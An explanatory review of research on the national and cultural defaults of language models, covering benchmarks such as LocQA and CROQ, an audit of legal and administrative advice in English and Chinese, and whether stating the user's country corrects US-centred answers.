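# Default national and cultural assumptions in language models, and whether telling a model the user's context corrects them

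## What a default context is and how a model can be told the user's context

Many everyday questions, such as when the tax year ends, what the legal drinking age is or how much notice an employer must give, have different correct answers in different countries. People often ask a chatbot such questions without saying where they live, and the large language model that generates the chatbot's text usually answers anyway. The country or culture that the answer fits is the model's *default context*, and saying that the model "assumes" it is shorthand for this fit. In *LUCid* (2026), a study of how assistants tailor answers to individuals, most responses to location-sensitive queries presumed a Western setting when the models had no information about the user. *Context conditioning* means supplying information about the user's place or culture so that the output depends on it. Researchers measure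 how strong the defaults are and how far conditioning corrects them.

A *locale-ambiguous question* names no place, but its correct answer depends on the *locale*, a country or region with its own facts, rules and customs. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "What is the emergency phone number?" Americans dial 911, while British callers dial 999 or 112, according to the government guidance *999 and 112*. Australia's main number is 000. *Using other emergency numbers*, from Australia's Department of Infrastructure, has a section headed "Do not use 911", and *Emergency calls*, from the country's communications regulator, ACMA, says that 911 belongs to the American emergency services and does not reach the Australian ones. A chatbot that replies only "911" is therefore correct for the United States but useless to a caller in Sydney. Asking in another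 language does not always help. When the question was asked in Spanish, Mor-Lan and colleagues recorded the answer "911", which is right in Mexico but wrong in Spain, where the number is 112.

### Text prediction and instruction tuning

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token can be a whole word or a fragment of one. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the tokens that actually came next in a huge collection of documents receive higher probabilities. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts a given text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to an even choice among 20 tokens at each step.

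A model with only this training is a *base model*. It continues the words "In an emergency, dial" roughly as its training documents would, and a large share of English web text comes from the United States. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) suggest that this imbalance is one plausible source of American defaults, and they cite Meta's Llama 3, for which only about 8% of the training text was in languages other than English.

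*Instruction tuning* then turns the base model into an assistant that follows requests. Developers train it further on sample conversations, and often on people's judgments of which answers are better. This stage may shape the default too, since a rater who doesn't know where the user lives has no reason to mark down an answer that says to call 911. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) found that giving evaluators some invented facts about the user changed their verdicts enough to reverse the ranking of some pairs of models.

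### The assumed country and the local fact

An answer to a locale-ambiguous question depends on which country the answer is for and on what the model has learned about that country. Probability theory gives a compact way to keep these apart. Write c for a possible context:

P(answer | question) = Σ_c P(c | question) × P(answer | question, c)

The vertical bar means "given", and the sum runs over all contexts. The first factor, P(c | question), is the weight on context c when the model has only the question, and it represents the assumed context. The second factor, P(answer | question, c), represents local knowledge, because it is the probability of the answer once the context is certain.

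Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) used the same form of equation in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* to explain how models learn from their prompts, with an integral in place of the sum and a hidden "concept" in place of the country. They assumed that every training document follows some concept, such as the usual order of facts in a Wikipedia biography, so a model must infer the concept from the words so far to predict well. They proved, for an idealized mixture of text sources, that the right concept comes to dominate as the prompt includes more examples, provided it differs enough from the other concepts. Small models that they trained on synthetic text behaved consistently with this result. Replacing concepts with countries goes beyond their proof, and a real network may not contain two separable factors, so the equation is best used as a way to sort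 errors.

A model may give an Australian "911" as the emergency number for either of two reasons. It may be able to produce 000 but give Australia too little weight, or it may weight Australia correctly but lack the local fact. Mor-Lan and colleagues draw the same distinction between retrieving knowledge and selecting the cultural frame from which to retrieve it. *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) illustrates it with the start of the school year: a model answers September to everyone, although it has probably memorized other countries' dates, because its training never taught it which date belongs to which country.

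Asking the question again with the country stated helps show whether an error came from the model's default context or from missing knowledge. If the model answers 000 to "What is the emergency number in Australia?", it has the fact, and the default caused the earlier error. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the fact or may have failed to use the country's name.

Conditioning directly corrects only the first factor. A clear statement that the user lives in Australia should push P(Australia | question) close to 1, which reduces the sum to a single term, P(answer | question, Australia). If that term is poor, for example because the question is about a tax rule that changed last month, the answer stays poor until someone adds the missing knowledge through further training or a web search. Adding knowledge does not tell the model which country the user is in. Mukherjee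 and colleagues test whether a model switches its answer when the same question applies to a different country. When they remove the country from the prompt, the switching rate is zero by construction because the two prompts are identical.

### One hundred users

A hypothetical example shows how a default affects different groups. Suppose 100 people ask a model for the emergency number, of whom 60 are American, 25 are British and 15 are Australian. For simplicity, assume each country has one correct number, which is 911 in the US, 999 in the UK and 000 in Australia. The table gives the share of correct answers under three policies.

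| Policy | 60 Americans | 25 Britons | 15 Australians | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer 911 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Answer at random, in proportion to the users | 60% | 25% | 15% | 44.5% |
| Users state their country | 100% | 90% | 90% | 96% |

In the second row, the model gives 911 to 60% of people, 999 to 25% and 000 to 15%, regardless of their country. An American therefore gets the right number 60% of the time, and the overall share of correct answers is 0.60² + 0.25² + 0.15² = 0.445. In the third row, stating the user's country is assumed to produce the right number every time for Americans and 90% of the time for everyone else, which gives 60 + 0.9 × 40 = 96 correct answers out of 100.

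If the model must give one number and has no clue to the user's country, no policy has higher average accuracy than "always 911". A developer who looks only at that average has reason to keep this policy, even though it always gives Australians the wrong number. Weighting each country equally does not reveal the difference between the first two policies, because both then score one third. Only separate accuracy figures for each country show which users get the wrong number.

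### Ways of supplying the context

A user's language is an *implicit cue*, a hint about the user's context that falls short of a statement. This cue is nearly always present, but it is weak. Mor-Lan and colleagues note that French is an official language in 29 countries. Wang and Suresh add that immigrants, international students and diaspora communities often write in the language they find most comfortable, which may not be the language of the country whose rules apply to them. For example, a Mandarin speaker in Toronto who asks about unemployment insurance needs to know the Canadian rules.

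Names and spelling are also implicit cues, and the formula describes their effect. Suppose one of the 100 users has written "colour", a spelling that Britons and Australians are ten times as likely to use as Americans. The weights for Americans, Britons and Australians change from 60, 25 and 15 to 60, 250 and 150, or about 13%, 54% and 33%. The best single guess changes from 911 to 999, which is right for a British user but still wrong for an Australian.

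An *explicit cue*, such as "I live in Turkey", removes that guesswork if the model uses it. Another method is *cultural prompting*, in which the researcher asks the model to answer as a person from a named country would. Researchers often use it when comparing a model's answers with the World Values Survey, a cross-national survey of values. Cultural prompting asks the model to imitate someone from the country, while a statement of residence tells it that the person it is helping lives there, so the two can produce different answers even when they name the same country.

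Users need not type their context each time. A developer can put it in the system prompt, a set of instructions that precedes the conversation and that users normally do not see. A system prompt can also change the answer without mentioning a place. For example, Wang and Suresh tried one that told the model to give only its single best response, which leaves less room for comparing countries. Malaviya and colleagues represent context as follow-up questions with the user's replies, and they note that an assistant could collect these by asking or keep them as memory from earlier chats.

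Developers can also label the training text with its origin. Mukherjee and colleagues put each news article's web address, country and continent before its text during training, so that their models could learn which facts go with which place. Someone still has to supply the label when a user asks a question.

### Facts and values

Unlike the emergency number, which anyone in the country can check, "Should grown children support their parents?" has no correct local answer, because people in the same country disagree. Naming the country narrows the range of answers without determining one. If 70% of a country's people say yes, a model that always answers yes for that country misrepresents the other 30%. Answering yes 70% of the time would reproduce the national split but still wouldn't identify what a particular user believes. Mor-Lan and colleagues restrict their test set, LocQA, to facts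 partly for this reason, and treat values and moral norms as a separate dimension.

Both sorts of question are common. Malaviya and colleagues used a model to sort 3,580 queries from five collections that developers use to test assistants. About 27% were closed-ended, with a specific answer, and about 19% were subjective. Most were open-ended, and a query could carry more than one label. Their list of details a query may leave out includes location, cultural background, age, profession, expertise and political views. Location may be enough to answer a question about a tax deadline, but for a question of value it is one attribute among many. A model that treats location as decisive there replaces an American default with a national stereotype.

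### Assume, ask, list or stay general

If a user asks for the emergency number without saying which country they are in, a model can assume the United States and answer "911". It can also ask for the country, or list several answers, such as 911 for the United States, 999 for Britain and 000 for Australia. Or it can advise the user to dial the local emergency number, which is correct everywhere but does not help users who do not know that number.

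Wang and Suresh want chatbots to ask for the user's location when a question clearly depends on national rules, or to state the scope of the answer at the start. They acknowledge that frequent questions slow the conversation and may burden newcomers who do not yet know the official vocabulary, and that long comparisons of countries are hard to read. *LUCid* favors openly acknowledging uncertainty or giving more than one answer. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models hold back when they should, gives credit for a request for clarification or an answer with several perspectives, but not for a single answer without a caveat.

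OpenAI (2025) was more willing to have its models guess in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how they should behave. The assistant should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. If asked about popular colleges in Rochester, it should answer for Rochester, New York, and mention that the user may have meant another one; replying only with "New York or Minnesota?" counts as a violation. But if asked for the roster of the Giants, it should find out which team the user means, unless its memory shows that the user supports one of them. The two requests look similar, and the document gives no more precise rule for distinguishing them than this weighing. A test prompt in *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) is stricter about when to ask. It tells the model to ask only if at least two plausible readings lead to different answers that it can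 reliably provide. In terms of the formula, asking the user is worthwhile when the context is uncertain and the local knowledge is good.

Any such rule needs a model that can detect when information is missing. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models that are now old, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on questions with several kinds of ambiguity, including unstated region. When told to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models recognized 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply told to answer, even the model that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Most of the models also judged many clear questions to be ambiguous, so a rule of asking whenever a model judged a question ambiguous would have produced many needless questions.

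Newer systems have not solved this. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied three research agents, programs that search the web and write long reports. One was built on GPT-5.4. The researchers removed details such as place, period or population from the requests and scored the reports against the original need. Most often the agents went ahead with no sign of having noticed the missing details. Their reports fitted the need less well, but the accuracy of their citations did not change significantly, so a well-sourced report could still answer the wrong question.

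In three of four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports in which the agent did not notice the gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents noticed the gap mainly when the user's intent was hardest to guess. If so, the comparison is between harder and easier requests, and it does not show whether stating the assumption did any harm. The scores also cover only the finished report, so they leave out the benefit to a user who reads "assuming you live in the United States" and can write back with a correction.

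## Tests with questions that name no country

A locale-ambiguous question can reveal a model's default context if someone has already worked out the correct answer for each country. The researcher can then check which countries the model's reply is right for. In *XLQA*, Roh, Ju and Lee (2025) measured the accuracy of answers in eight languages to questions such as how long the Twin Towers took to build. In Korean, "Twin Towers" can refer to the LG Twin Towers in South Korea. An accuracy score alone gives less information about the model's default, because a wrong answer lowers the score without showing which country the model assumed.

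### LocQA and its US-bias score

Mor-Lan and colleagues, most of them at Google Research, designed LocQA to identify which country a model assumes. It has 44 questions in 12 languages, on matters such as the drinking age, the shape of a stop sign and the start of the fiscal year. Bilingual annotators answered each question for every country with at least a million native speakers of the language, and a second annotator checked the answers. This produced 2,156 answers across 49 locales, each a pairing of a language and a country. Spanish has 20 locales, while Hebrew, Hindi, Italian and Japanese have one each. A country can be paired with several languages, as the United States is with English and Spanish.

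The translations had to leave the country ambiguous. In Hebrew, for example, annotators used the general word for a parliament, because "Knesset" would have pointed to Israel. The researchers put each question to 32 models with no instructions, so the language was the only hint about the user. Each model gave 44 × 12 = 528 replies. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the replies with the answer key, and its judgments matched human checkers' judgments in 92% of a sample of 80.

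Simply counting American answers would exaggerate the bias, because many are also correct elsewhere. The US-bias score therefore subtracts the overlap:

US bias = observed frequency of the US answer − expected frequency of the US answer

The observed frequency is the share of questions for which the reply includes the US answer. The expected frequency is the share of the language's locales where that answer is correct, averaged over the questions. Stop signs are octagons in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, as in the United States, so the expected frequency for that question in German is 100%, and replying "octagon" adds nothing to the score. Japan's stop sign is a triangle, so the same reply in Japanese counts in full. Mor-Lan and colleagues computed the score for each of the 11 languages other than English and averaged the results.

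Across the 32 models, replies included the US answer 50% of the time, against an expected 26%, so the average US bias was 0.24 (0.50 − 0.26). Scores for individual models ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4. Newer models have replaced even the latest ones tested, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, so today's levels may differ.

Mor-Lan and colleagues sorted the US-centered replies into types:

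| Type | What the reply does | Example | Share of all replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Gives the correct local answer and adds the US one | Asked in Korean for "my" telephone country code, it lists +82 for Korea, +1 for the US and Canada, and +81 for Japan | 17.5% |
| Selection | Gives the local option that matches the US, where the language's countries differ | Asked in Spanish for the emergency number, it answers "911" | 8.7% |
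| Erasure | Gives the US answer instead of a local one | Asked in French when the constitution was signed, it answers September 17, 1787 | 6.5% |
| Framing | Explains the local answer by comparison with the US | Asked in Spanish how many forms verbs have, it adds the figures for English | 1.4% |

Most of the remaining US answers were correct by coincidence. Mor-Lan and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "21" when asked in Indonesian for the legal drinking age, which is 21 in both Indonesia and the United States.

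### When a high score reflects good behavior

Intrusion is the most common type, and it is often harmless. The Korean reply in the table, for example, begins with a note that the code depends on the user's location. The reply is useful to Korean speakers in both Seoul and Los Angeles, but it raises the US-bias score as much as a reply of just "+1" would.

An assistant can get a high or a negative score without assuming that the user is American. One that always lists both the local answer and the US answer would have an observed frequency of 100%, so its score would be 1 − 0.26 = 0.74, well above Grok 4's. One that always asks which country the user means, and never gives an answer, would score 0 − 0.26 = −0.26, which looks like a bias against the United States.

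Listing raises the score even when the model does not favor the United States. Suppose a language has four locales and the US answer is correct in one of them. The expected frequency is 25%, but a reply that covers all four locales must include that answer, so the question scores 0.75. In Spanish, a complete list always includes the US answer because the United States is one of the 20 locales.

Mor-Lan and colleagues checked whether replies without a usable answer distorted their results. The grading model found no answer from the key in 18.2% of replies, ranging from 5% to 51% across models. Models that gave usable answers more often had higher US bias (correlation 0.80). But when the researchers recalculated the score using only replies with a usable answer, the ranking of the models stayed similar (rank correlation 0.81). This check does not account for models that give several answers.

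Erasure is therefore the clearest evidence of a harmful default, and it occurred in about one reply in 15. Even then, the model may not know the local fact. Selection is harder to interpret. The number 911 is also correct in Mexico, which has the most Spanish speakers, so a model that always guessed the largest Spanish-speaking country would give the same answer.

The US-bias score also varied with the subject of the question. It was 0.30 for questions about the state and the country, such as those on currency and government, but only 0.05 for law. On the law questions the US answer was correct for 54% of locales, so the score could not have exceeded 0.46. The published list also has only three law questions, on jaywalking, paid vacation and pepper spray, far fewer than in Wang and Suresh's audit of legal and administrative advice. Another nine questions concern language, such as the longest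 word in the dictionary. For these the "US answer" is the English one, so their score of 0.23 shows that models answer about English, not that they assume the user is in the United States.

### Countries that share a language

LocQA also measures which countries a model favors within one language. Each locale's regional score is its observed share of matching answers divided by its expected share, so a score above 1 means that the model's answers fit that locale more often than expected. Mor-Lan and colleagues define a model's regional distortion as the average distance of these scores from 1.

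In Spanish, the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina scored above 1, while Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador scored below 1. In English, the United States gained, while South Africa, New Zealand and Australia lost. In French, France gained, while Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo lost.

Averaged over the models, the regional scores rose with the logarithm of the number of people in the locale who speak the language. This fit accounted for 41% of the variation between locales (R² = 0.41), whereas a straight-line fit to population accounted for 14%. A locale with ten times as many speakers would be expected to score only 0.19 higher.

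Small countries are under-represented, but far less than they would be if answers followed population in direct proportion. Mor-Lan and colleagues call the models "demographic probability engines", which suggests a much steeper relationship. Factors other than population also account for more than half of the variation. The Democratic Republic of the Congo scored low despite having one of the world's largest French-speaking populations. The amount of text a country has online could explain both a country's high score and part of the link with population, but LocQA does not test this.

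Lists distort the regional score as well. For example, a question might have three locales, A, B and C, where A and B share an answer and C has its own. The expected shares are 40%, 40% and 20%, because an answer shared by two locales counts twice for each of them. A model that picks a locale at random and answers for it will match these shares on average. A model that lists both answers matches each locale once, so each gets 33.3%. Dividing by the expected shares gives C a score of 33.3 / 20 = 1.67, while A and B score 0.83. C appears over-represented because its answer is unusual, even though the list is complete. This may have raised the United States' score in Spanish, where its rules often differ from those of the other locales.

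### Instruction tuning makes replies longer lists

To see how training affects these defaults, Mor-Lan and colleagues compared about a dozen open-weight base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Base models only continue text, so every prompt began with three solved examples to show the format. The examples used questions whose answers are the same everywhere, such as 2 + 2 and the planet closest to the Sun, to avoid suggesting a country.

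In every model family, the tuned version showed more US bias than the untuned one. Larger models also showed more of it than smaller ones, with or without tuning. But regional distortion tended to fall after tuning, so the answers were spread more evenly over the countries that share a language.

Longer lists of answers could explain both changes. Tuned models gave more answers per question, and a longer list is less likely to be dominated by one Spanish-speaking country but more likely to include the American answer. The models whose lists grew most also had the largest increases in US bias (a correlation of 0.95). The correlation between list growth and the fall in regional distortion was 0.47, which is too weak to rule out chance with so few models.

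Mor-Lan and colleagues conclude that tuned models try to be inclusive and then consistently choose the United States as the extra example. LocQA cannot fully support the claim that they consistently choose the United States, because the grading model received only the US answer and the answers for the language's own locales. In the Korean reply about telephone codes, it could record +82 and +1 but not Japan's +81. A reply listing ten countries, including Korea and the United States, would therefore be recorded the same way as a reply listing only those two. A test has to record every country that models mention to show whether they favor the United States over other foreign countries.

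### Stating the locale in LocQA

Mor-Lan and colleagues also repeated the test with the country stated, in prompts such as "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" The US answer is then wrong unless it is also correct for the stated country. They recorded each model's accuracy and the percentage of its errors that were the US answer.

More accurate models had a larger percentage of American errors. The correlation was 0.49 across all the models and 0.64 among those with accuracy above 70%. Mor-Lan and colleagues take this as a sign that the American default persists as models improve. But the percentage is a share of a shrinking number of errors, as a hypothetical example shows:

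| Model | Correct answers out of 100 | Errors | US answers among the errors | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 70 | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| Stronger | 95 | 5 | 2 | 40% |

The stronger model gives a third as many American answers as the weaker one, but they make up twice as large a share of its mistakes. The correlation would appear if better training removed random mistakes faster than American ones, even if both declined. The correlation is still useful to developers, because it suggests that American answers become a larger share of the remaining mistakes.

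The grading rule may also inflate the share. It required the grading model to note any mention of the US answer, even one made for comparison, so a wrong answer about Mexico that correctly described the American rule could count as an American error. The retest also does not show how much stating the country helped. Measuring that improvement, called the explicit–implicit localization gap, requires comparable scores for the same questions with and without the country.

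### Asking the model to choose a place

Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, recorded which countries the models mentioned. Their test set, CROQ, has 1,320 questions in each of 24 languages, on 66 subjects from folklore to labor. The questions have no single correct answer. One is about what values shape family life "in region/place", followed by the instruction "Be brief. Choose yourself the place." Another model, GPT-4o mini, extracted up to five places from each reply. The researchers checked 264 replies by hand and found the extraction 98% accurate on them.

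The study tested eight models, most of them small or now old, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3.2. The language of the prompt strongly influenced which country the models named, even though the prompt allowed any place in the world. On average, about 66% of replies named a country where that language is official. The figure was 78% for GPT-4o mini and 43% for Command R.

After setting those countries aside, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues found that Japan was mentioned most often, an average of 577 times per language across the eight models. The United States had 414 mentions, India 197, China 170 and France 153. Japan led even in English, with 2,893 mentions in 10,560 replies, compared with 2,028 for the United States.

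Part of Japan's overall lead comes from how mentions were counted. The count excludes the countries of the prompt language, which removes American mentions from the English results but keeps Japan's large English total. In the 22 languages other than English and Japanese, Japan had 10,368 mentions and the United States had 8,782. Japan led in 11 of those languages, including Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the United States led in the other 11, including Korean, Persian and Swahili. Five models mentioned Japan more often, GPT-4o mini and Command R mentioned the United States more often, and Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned each 1,493 times.

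The order of countries also changed with the subject. The United States led on geography and the economy, while Japan fell to third or fourth place on politics and history. Replies covered more countries in languages with more text on the web. In Hausa, which has little web text, almost a third of replies named no identifiable place, so the Hausa results describe only the questions that the models answered.

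### Training stages in CROQ

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also compared eight base models with their tuned versions, using only the English questions. The base models again needed solved examples in the prompt. Their averages, out of 1,320 questions, were as follows:

| | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Missing answers | 243 | 13 |
| Mentions of Japan | 148 | 341 |
| Mentions of the United States | 299 | 343 |
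| Mentions of India | 146 | 92 |
| Different countries mentioned | 116 | 149 |
| Evenness of mentions (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.65 |

Evenness here is normalized entropy, which equals 1 if every country on a model's list appears equally often. Tuned models named more countries, but their replies concentrated on a few of them. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues conclude that post-training (all training after the base stage) makes models favor both Japan and the United States more.

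After tuning, mentions of Japan rose in all eight models. Mentions of the United States rose in four and fell in four, including all three Qwen models. The average increase in US mentions disappears when only answered questions are counted. Base models mentioned the United States about 28 times per 100 answered questions, and tuned models about 26 times. The rate for Japan rose from 14 to 26.

Tuning raised the US-bias score on LocQA, where models were free to list several answers. CROQ asks for one place, so models have little reason to list several, and the American share hardly changed after tuning. The two tests differ in language, subject and models, so the comparison is loose, but it is consistent with much of LocQA's increase coming from longer lists.

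Fernandez de Landa and colleagues looked for the training stage responsible for this concentration in OLMo, a family of models with published intermediate versions. The largest shift came with supervised fine-tuning, the first part of instruction tuning, which trains the model on sample conversations. In OLMo-3-7B, this stage raised mentions of Japan from 35 to 395, but mentions of the United States only from 186 to 212. In OLMo-2-7B, mentions of the United States rose from 97 to 520 and mentions of Japan from 64 to 130. Later tuning left most of the concentration in place.

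Two generations of the same family thus moved toward different countries, which suggests that the particular sample conversations caused the shifts. Nobody in this study examined those conversations, so the reason for Japan's prominence is unknown. Differences between the base and tuned prompts do not seem to explain it, because three tuned OLMo models showed broadly similar preferences when given the base models' prompt.

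*Whose Norms?* (2026) also suggests that the direction of the change depends on the training data. It compared base and tuned models on conflicts between a cultural norm and a person's own preference. Tuning moved Llama toward allowing the preference and moved Mistral and DeepSeek toward following the norm.

A later stage of tuning can turn a slight preference into a near certainty. Here developers give each answer a reward, often estimated from people's ratings, and train the model to earn more of it without straying too far from its starting point. In the ideal case, the result is:

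P_tuned(answer) ∝ P_base(answer) × exp(β × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and β is larger when the developer lets the model move further from the base. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and the first has a reward 0.1 higher. The first answer's probability becomes 73% with β = 10 and more than 99% with β = 50. If raters only slightly favored a short American answer over one that covered several countries, tuning with a large β could almost eliminate the longer answer.

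Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favor one side of a cultural value, such as individualism over collectivism, in everyday decisions. In supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they also became worse at taking the opposite side when a prompt explicitly told them to, so a narrow default can come with a weaker response to context.

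In most failures of this kind, the model could no longer identify which answer expressed the requested value. Training it only to distinguish the two sides restored much of its ability to follow the instruction and left the default mostly unchanged. The experiment concerns values and uses deliberately lopsided data, so it does not show that ordinary tuning makes a model worse at using a stated country to find a local fact.

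### How far the default is Western

Japan's position in CROQ is hard to reconcile with a general Western default, and so is the overall count, in which India and China came ahead of every European country. But CROQ questions have the model pick an example, while LocQA questions require a fact that the user presumably needs. A model could pick Japan as an interesting example when asked about traditional dances and still give an American emergency number. The CROQ results therefore qualify claims about which cultures models bring up, but they are much weaker evidence about where models assume the user lives.

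Everyday requests give a different ranking of countries. For *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models*, Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues (2025) used English prompts that neither named a country nor told the model to choose one, such as a request for dishes to recommend to a friend who is a chef. They checked the answers for foods, festivals, landmarks, athletes and other items from 29 countries. American items appeared in 63% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers and 53% of GPT-4o's, while Japanese items appeared in 15% and 22%.

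Sport contributed a good deal to the American lead. Without athletes and teams, Gemini's average for the United States falls to 52%, compared with 43% for China and 42% for Germany. The GPT-4o averages are less reliable, because the published scores for clothing match those for historical events in all 29 countries, which suggests a copying error. The test also has only five prompts per subject, and some of them ask about the whole world. Even so, the results show that Japan's lead in English does not carry over to requests that don't tell the model to choose a place. The countries behind the United States were not mainly Western. Argentina came second for Gemini, and China and India came second and third for GPT-4o.

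Asking about a disputed invention in another language can add a local candidate to a model's answer without displacing the dominant one. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models, in 12 languages, who deserved credit for 21 disputed inventions and discoveries. Russians often credit Alexander Popov with the radio, and the models named him in 85% of answers in Russian but in only about half of those in other languages. They named the Italian Guglielmo Marconi in 98% to 100% of answers whatever the language, as they did Bell, Newton and the Wright brothers.

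Only 4.6% of the answers presented one person's claim as settled and left out all rivals, so the imbalance was mostly in which claimants the answers named. Answers to questions in Russian usually named both Popov and Marconi, while answers to questions in other languages often named Marconi but not Popov. Longer answers do not explain the difference, because answers in the claimant's own language were slightly shorter on average. This pattern resembles LocQA's intrusions, in which the language adds the local answer without removing the dominant one. Marconi is among the names that appear across languages, which suggests that worldwide fame matters as well as an American or British connection.

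Results for figurative language are even less consistent. *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) compared metaphors that models wrote when no culture was named with metaphors written for particular cultures. For time and death, the metaphors with no named culture were closer in meaning to the American ones than to those of some other cultures. For success, they were sometimes closer to another culture's metaphors than to the American ones. For freedom, the result depended on which culture the researchers compared with the United States.

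## What chatbots assume in legal and administrative advice

LocQA has only three questions about law, although a wrong guess about the country can harm a user more when the question is about tax or dismissal than when it is about stop signs. Wang and Suresh audited chatbots' legal and administrative advice with 60 prompts on taxes, labor, health care, education, data protection and similar subjects. Each prompt is a short phrase, such as "Tax filing and payment procedures" or "Minimum wage setting mechanisms". They removed the names of countries, statutes and agencies, and a bilingual researcher wrote matching versions in English and Mandarin Chinese.

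Seven models answered the prompts, four from American developers (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese developers (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B). Each model received every prompt in both languages under three conditions: no system prompt, a system prompt that requested a helpful and concise answer, and one that required a single best answer. One answer per combination gives 60 × 2 × 7 × 3 = 2,520 answers.

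### How the answers were labeled

A bilingual annotator read all 2,520 answers, without knowing which model had written them, and recorded whose rules each one mainly used. An answer that described American federal tax brackets and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) was labeled "US". One that gave both American and Chinese brackets was "Multiple", and one that said only that most countries tax income progressively was "Generic". The other labels were "China", "None" for refusals and off-topic replies, and "Other" for any other single jurisdiction, meaning a place with its own law, including the European Union.

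A second coder labeled 150 of the answers independently and agreed with the first on 125 of them, or 83.3%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so Wang and Suresh also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With raw agreement of 83.3%, the coders' kappa of 0.78 implies a chance agreement of about 24%, since (0.833 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24) = 0.78. A kappa of 0.78 is good for a judgment of this kind. But both coders could see which language an answer was in, so if they expected Chinese answers to be about China, that may have led them to code doubtful cases the same way.

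The labels also do not distinguish stated assumptions from unstated ones. An answer that begins "In the United States" and an answer that mentions the IRS without explanation both count as "US", although only the first alerts a Canadian reader to the assumption. The shares below therefore show how often models chose one country's rules, and only some of those answers would mislead anyone.

### English and Chinese answers

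Wang and Suresh report most of their percentages separately for models from American and Chinese developers. The table combines the two groups, weighting each of the seven models equally.

| System prompt | Language | US | China | Other | Multiple | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | English | 23.6% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 46.2% | 25.5% |
| None | Chinese | 1.0% | 51.0% | 0.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
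| Helpful and concise | English | 25.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 28.1% | 45.2% |
| Helpful and concise | Chinese | 1.4% | 45.2% | 0.2% | 9.5% | 43.6% |
| Single best answer | English | 74.5% | 0.7% | 16.0% | 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Single best answer | Chinese | 2.4% | 53.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 42.9% |

When the system prompt required one answer, 74.5% of the English answers used American rules and 53.3% of the Chinese answers used China's. Without that requirement, the English figure was only about a quarter, and most English answers compared several countries or stayed general. Wang and Suresh treat the requirement as a test of which country a model picks when it has to choose one. A model might have to make a similar choice in a voice assistant with room for only one short reply.

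In Chinese, a system prompt asking for a single answer made little difference. About half of the answers used China's rules without any system prompt, and most of the rest stayed general even with it. In ordinary use, a Chinese speaker is about twice as likely as an English speaker to get an answer for one assumed country. Of the 1,260 Chinese answers, only six used the rules of a single place other than China or the United States, such as Singapore, where Mandarin is an official language.

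The wording of the prompts may explain part of this. The Chinese prompts are in simplified characters, which mainland China uses and Taiwan does not, and the prompt on administrative appeals uses the mainland's legal term for them. The English prompts contain weaker cues. Two spell "labor" the American way, while another is about value-added tax, which the United States does not have. Wang and Suresh acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of language from the effect of translated wording.

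### Differences between models

The next table gives the share of each model's answers that used the rules of its developer's own country, across all three conditions.

| Model | Developer's country | English prompts | Chinese prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | US | 53.9% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | US | 49.4% | 2.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | US | 43.3% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | US | 25.0% | 0% |
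| Qwen3.5-9B | China | 3.3% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | China | 6.7% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | China | 0% | 37.8% |

The language of the prompt affects which country's rules a model uses far more than the developer's country does. In English, the Chinese developers' models used American rules in 38.7% of answers, compared with 42.9% for the American developers' models. In Chinese, the American developers' models used China's rules in 48.8% of answers, compared with 51.3% for the Chinese developers' models.

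All seven models moved in the same direction under all three system prompts. The size of the shift is less certain, because seven models are a small sample. With no system prompt, switching from English to Chinese raised the American models' use of China's rules by 42.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 17 to 65.

### Why language is a poor guide to jurisdiction

Migrants and students abroad often write in a language that suggests they live in a different country, and they have more reason than most people to ask about local rules. Someone who has filed taxes in the same country for 20 years may not need a chatbot to explain the procedure, but a new arrival probably does. Migrants therefore probably make up a larger share of the people asking these questions than of all speakers of the language. A chatbot that guesses a user's country from where most speakers live would then be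 wrong more often than the share of speakers living elsewhere suggests.

English poses a further problem because dozens of countries use it in law and government. A user in Dublin, Lagos or Auckland can write in an official language of the country they live in and still get advice based on American rules.

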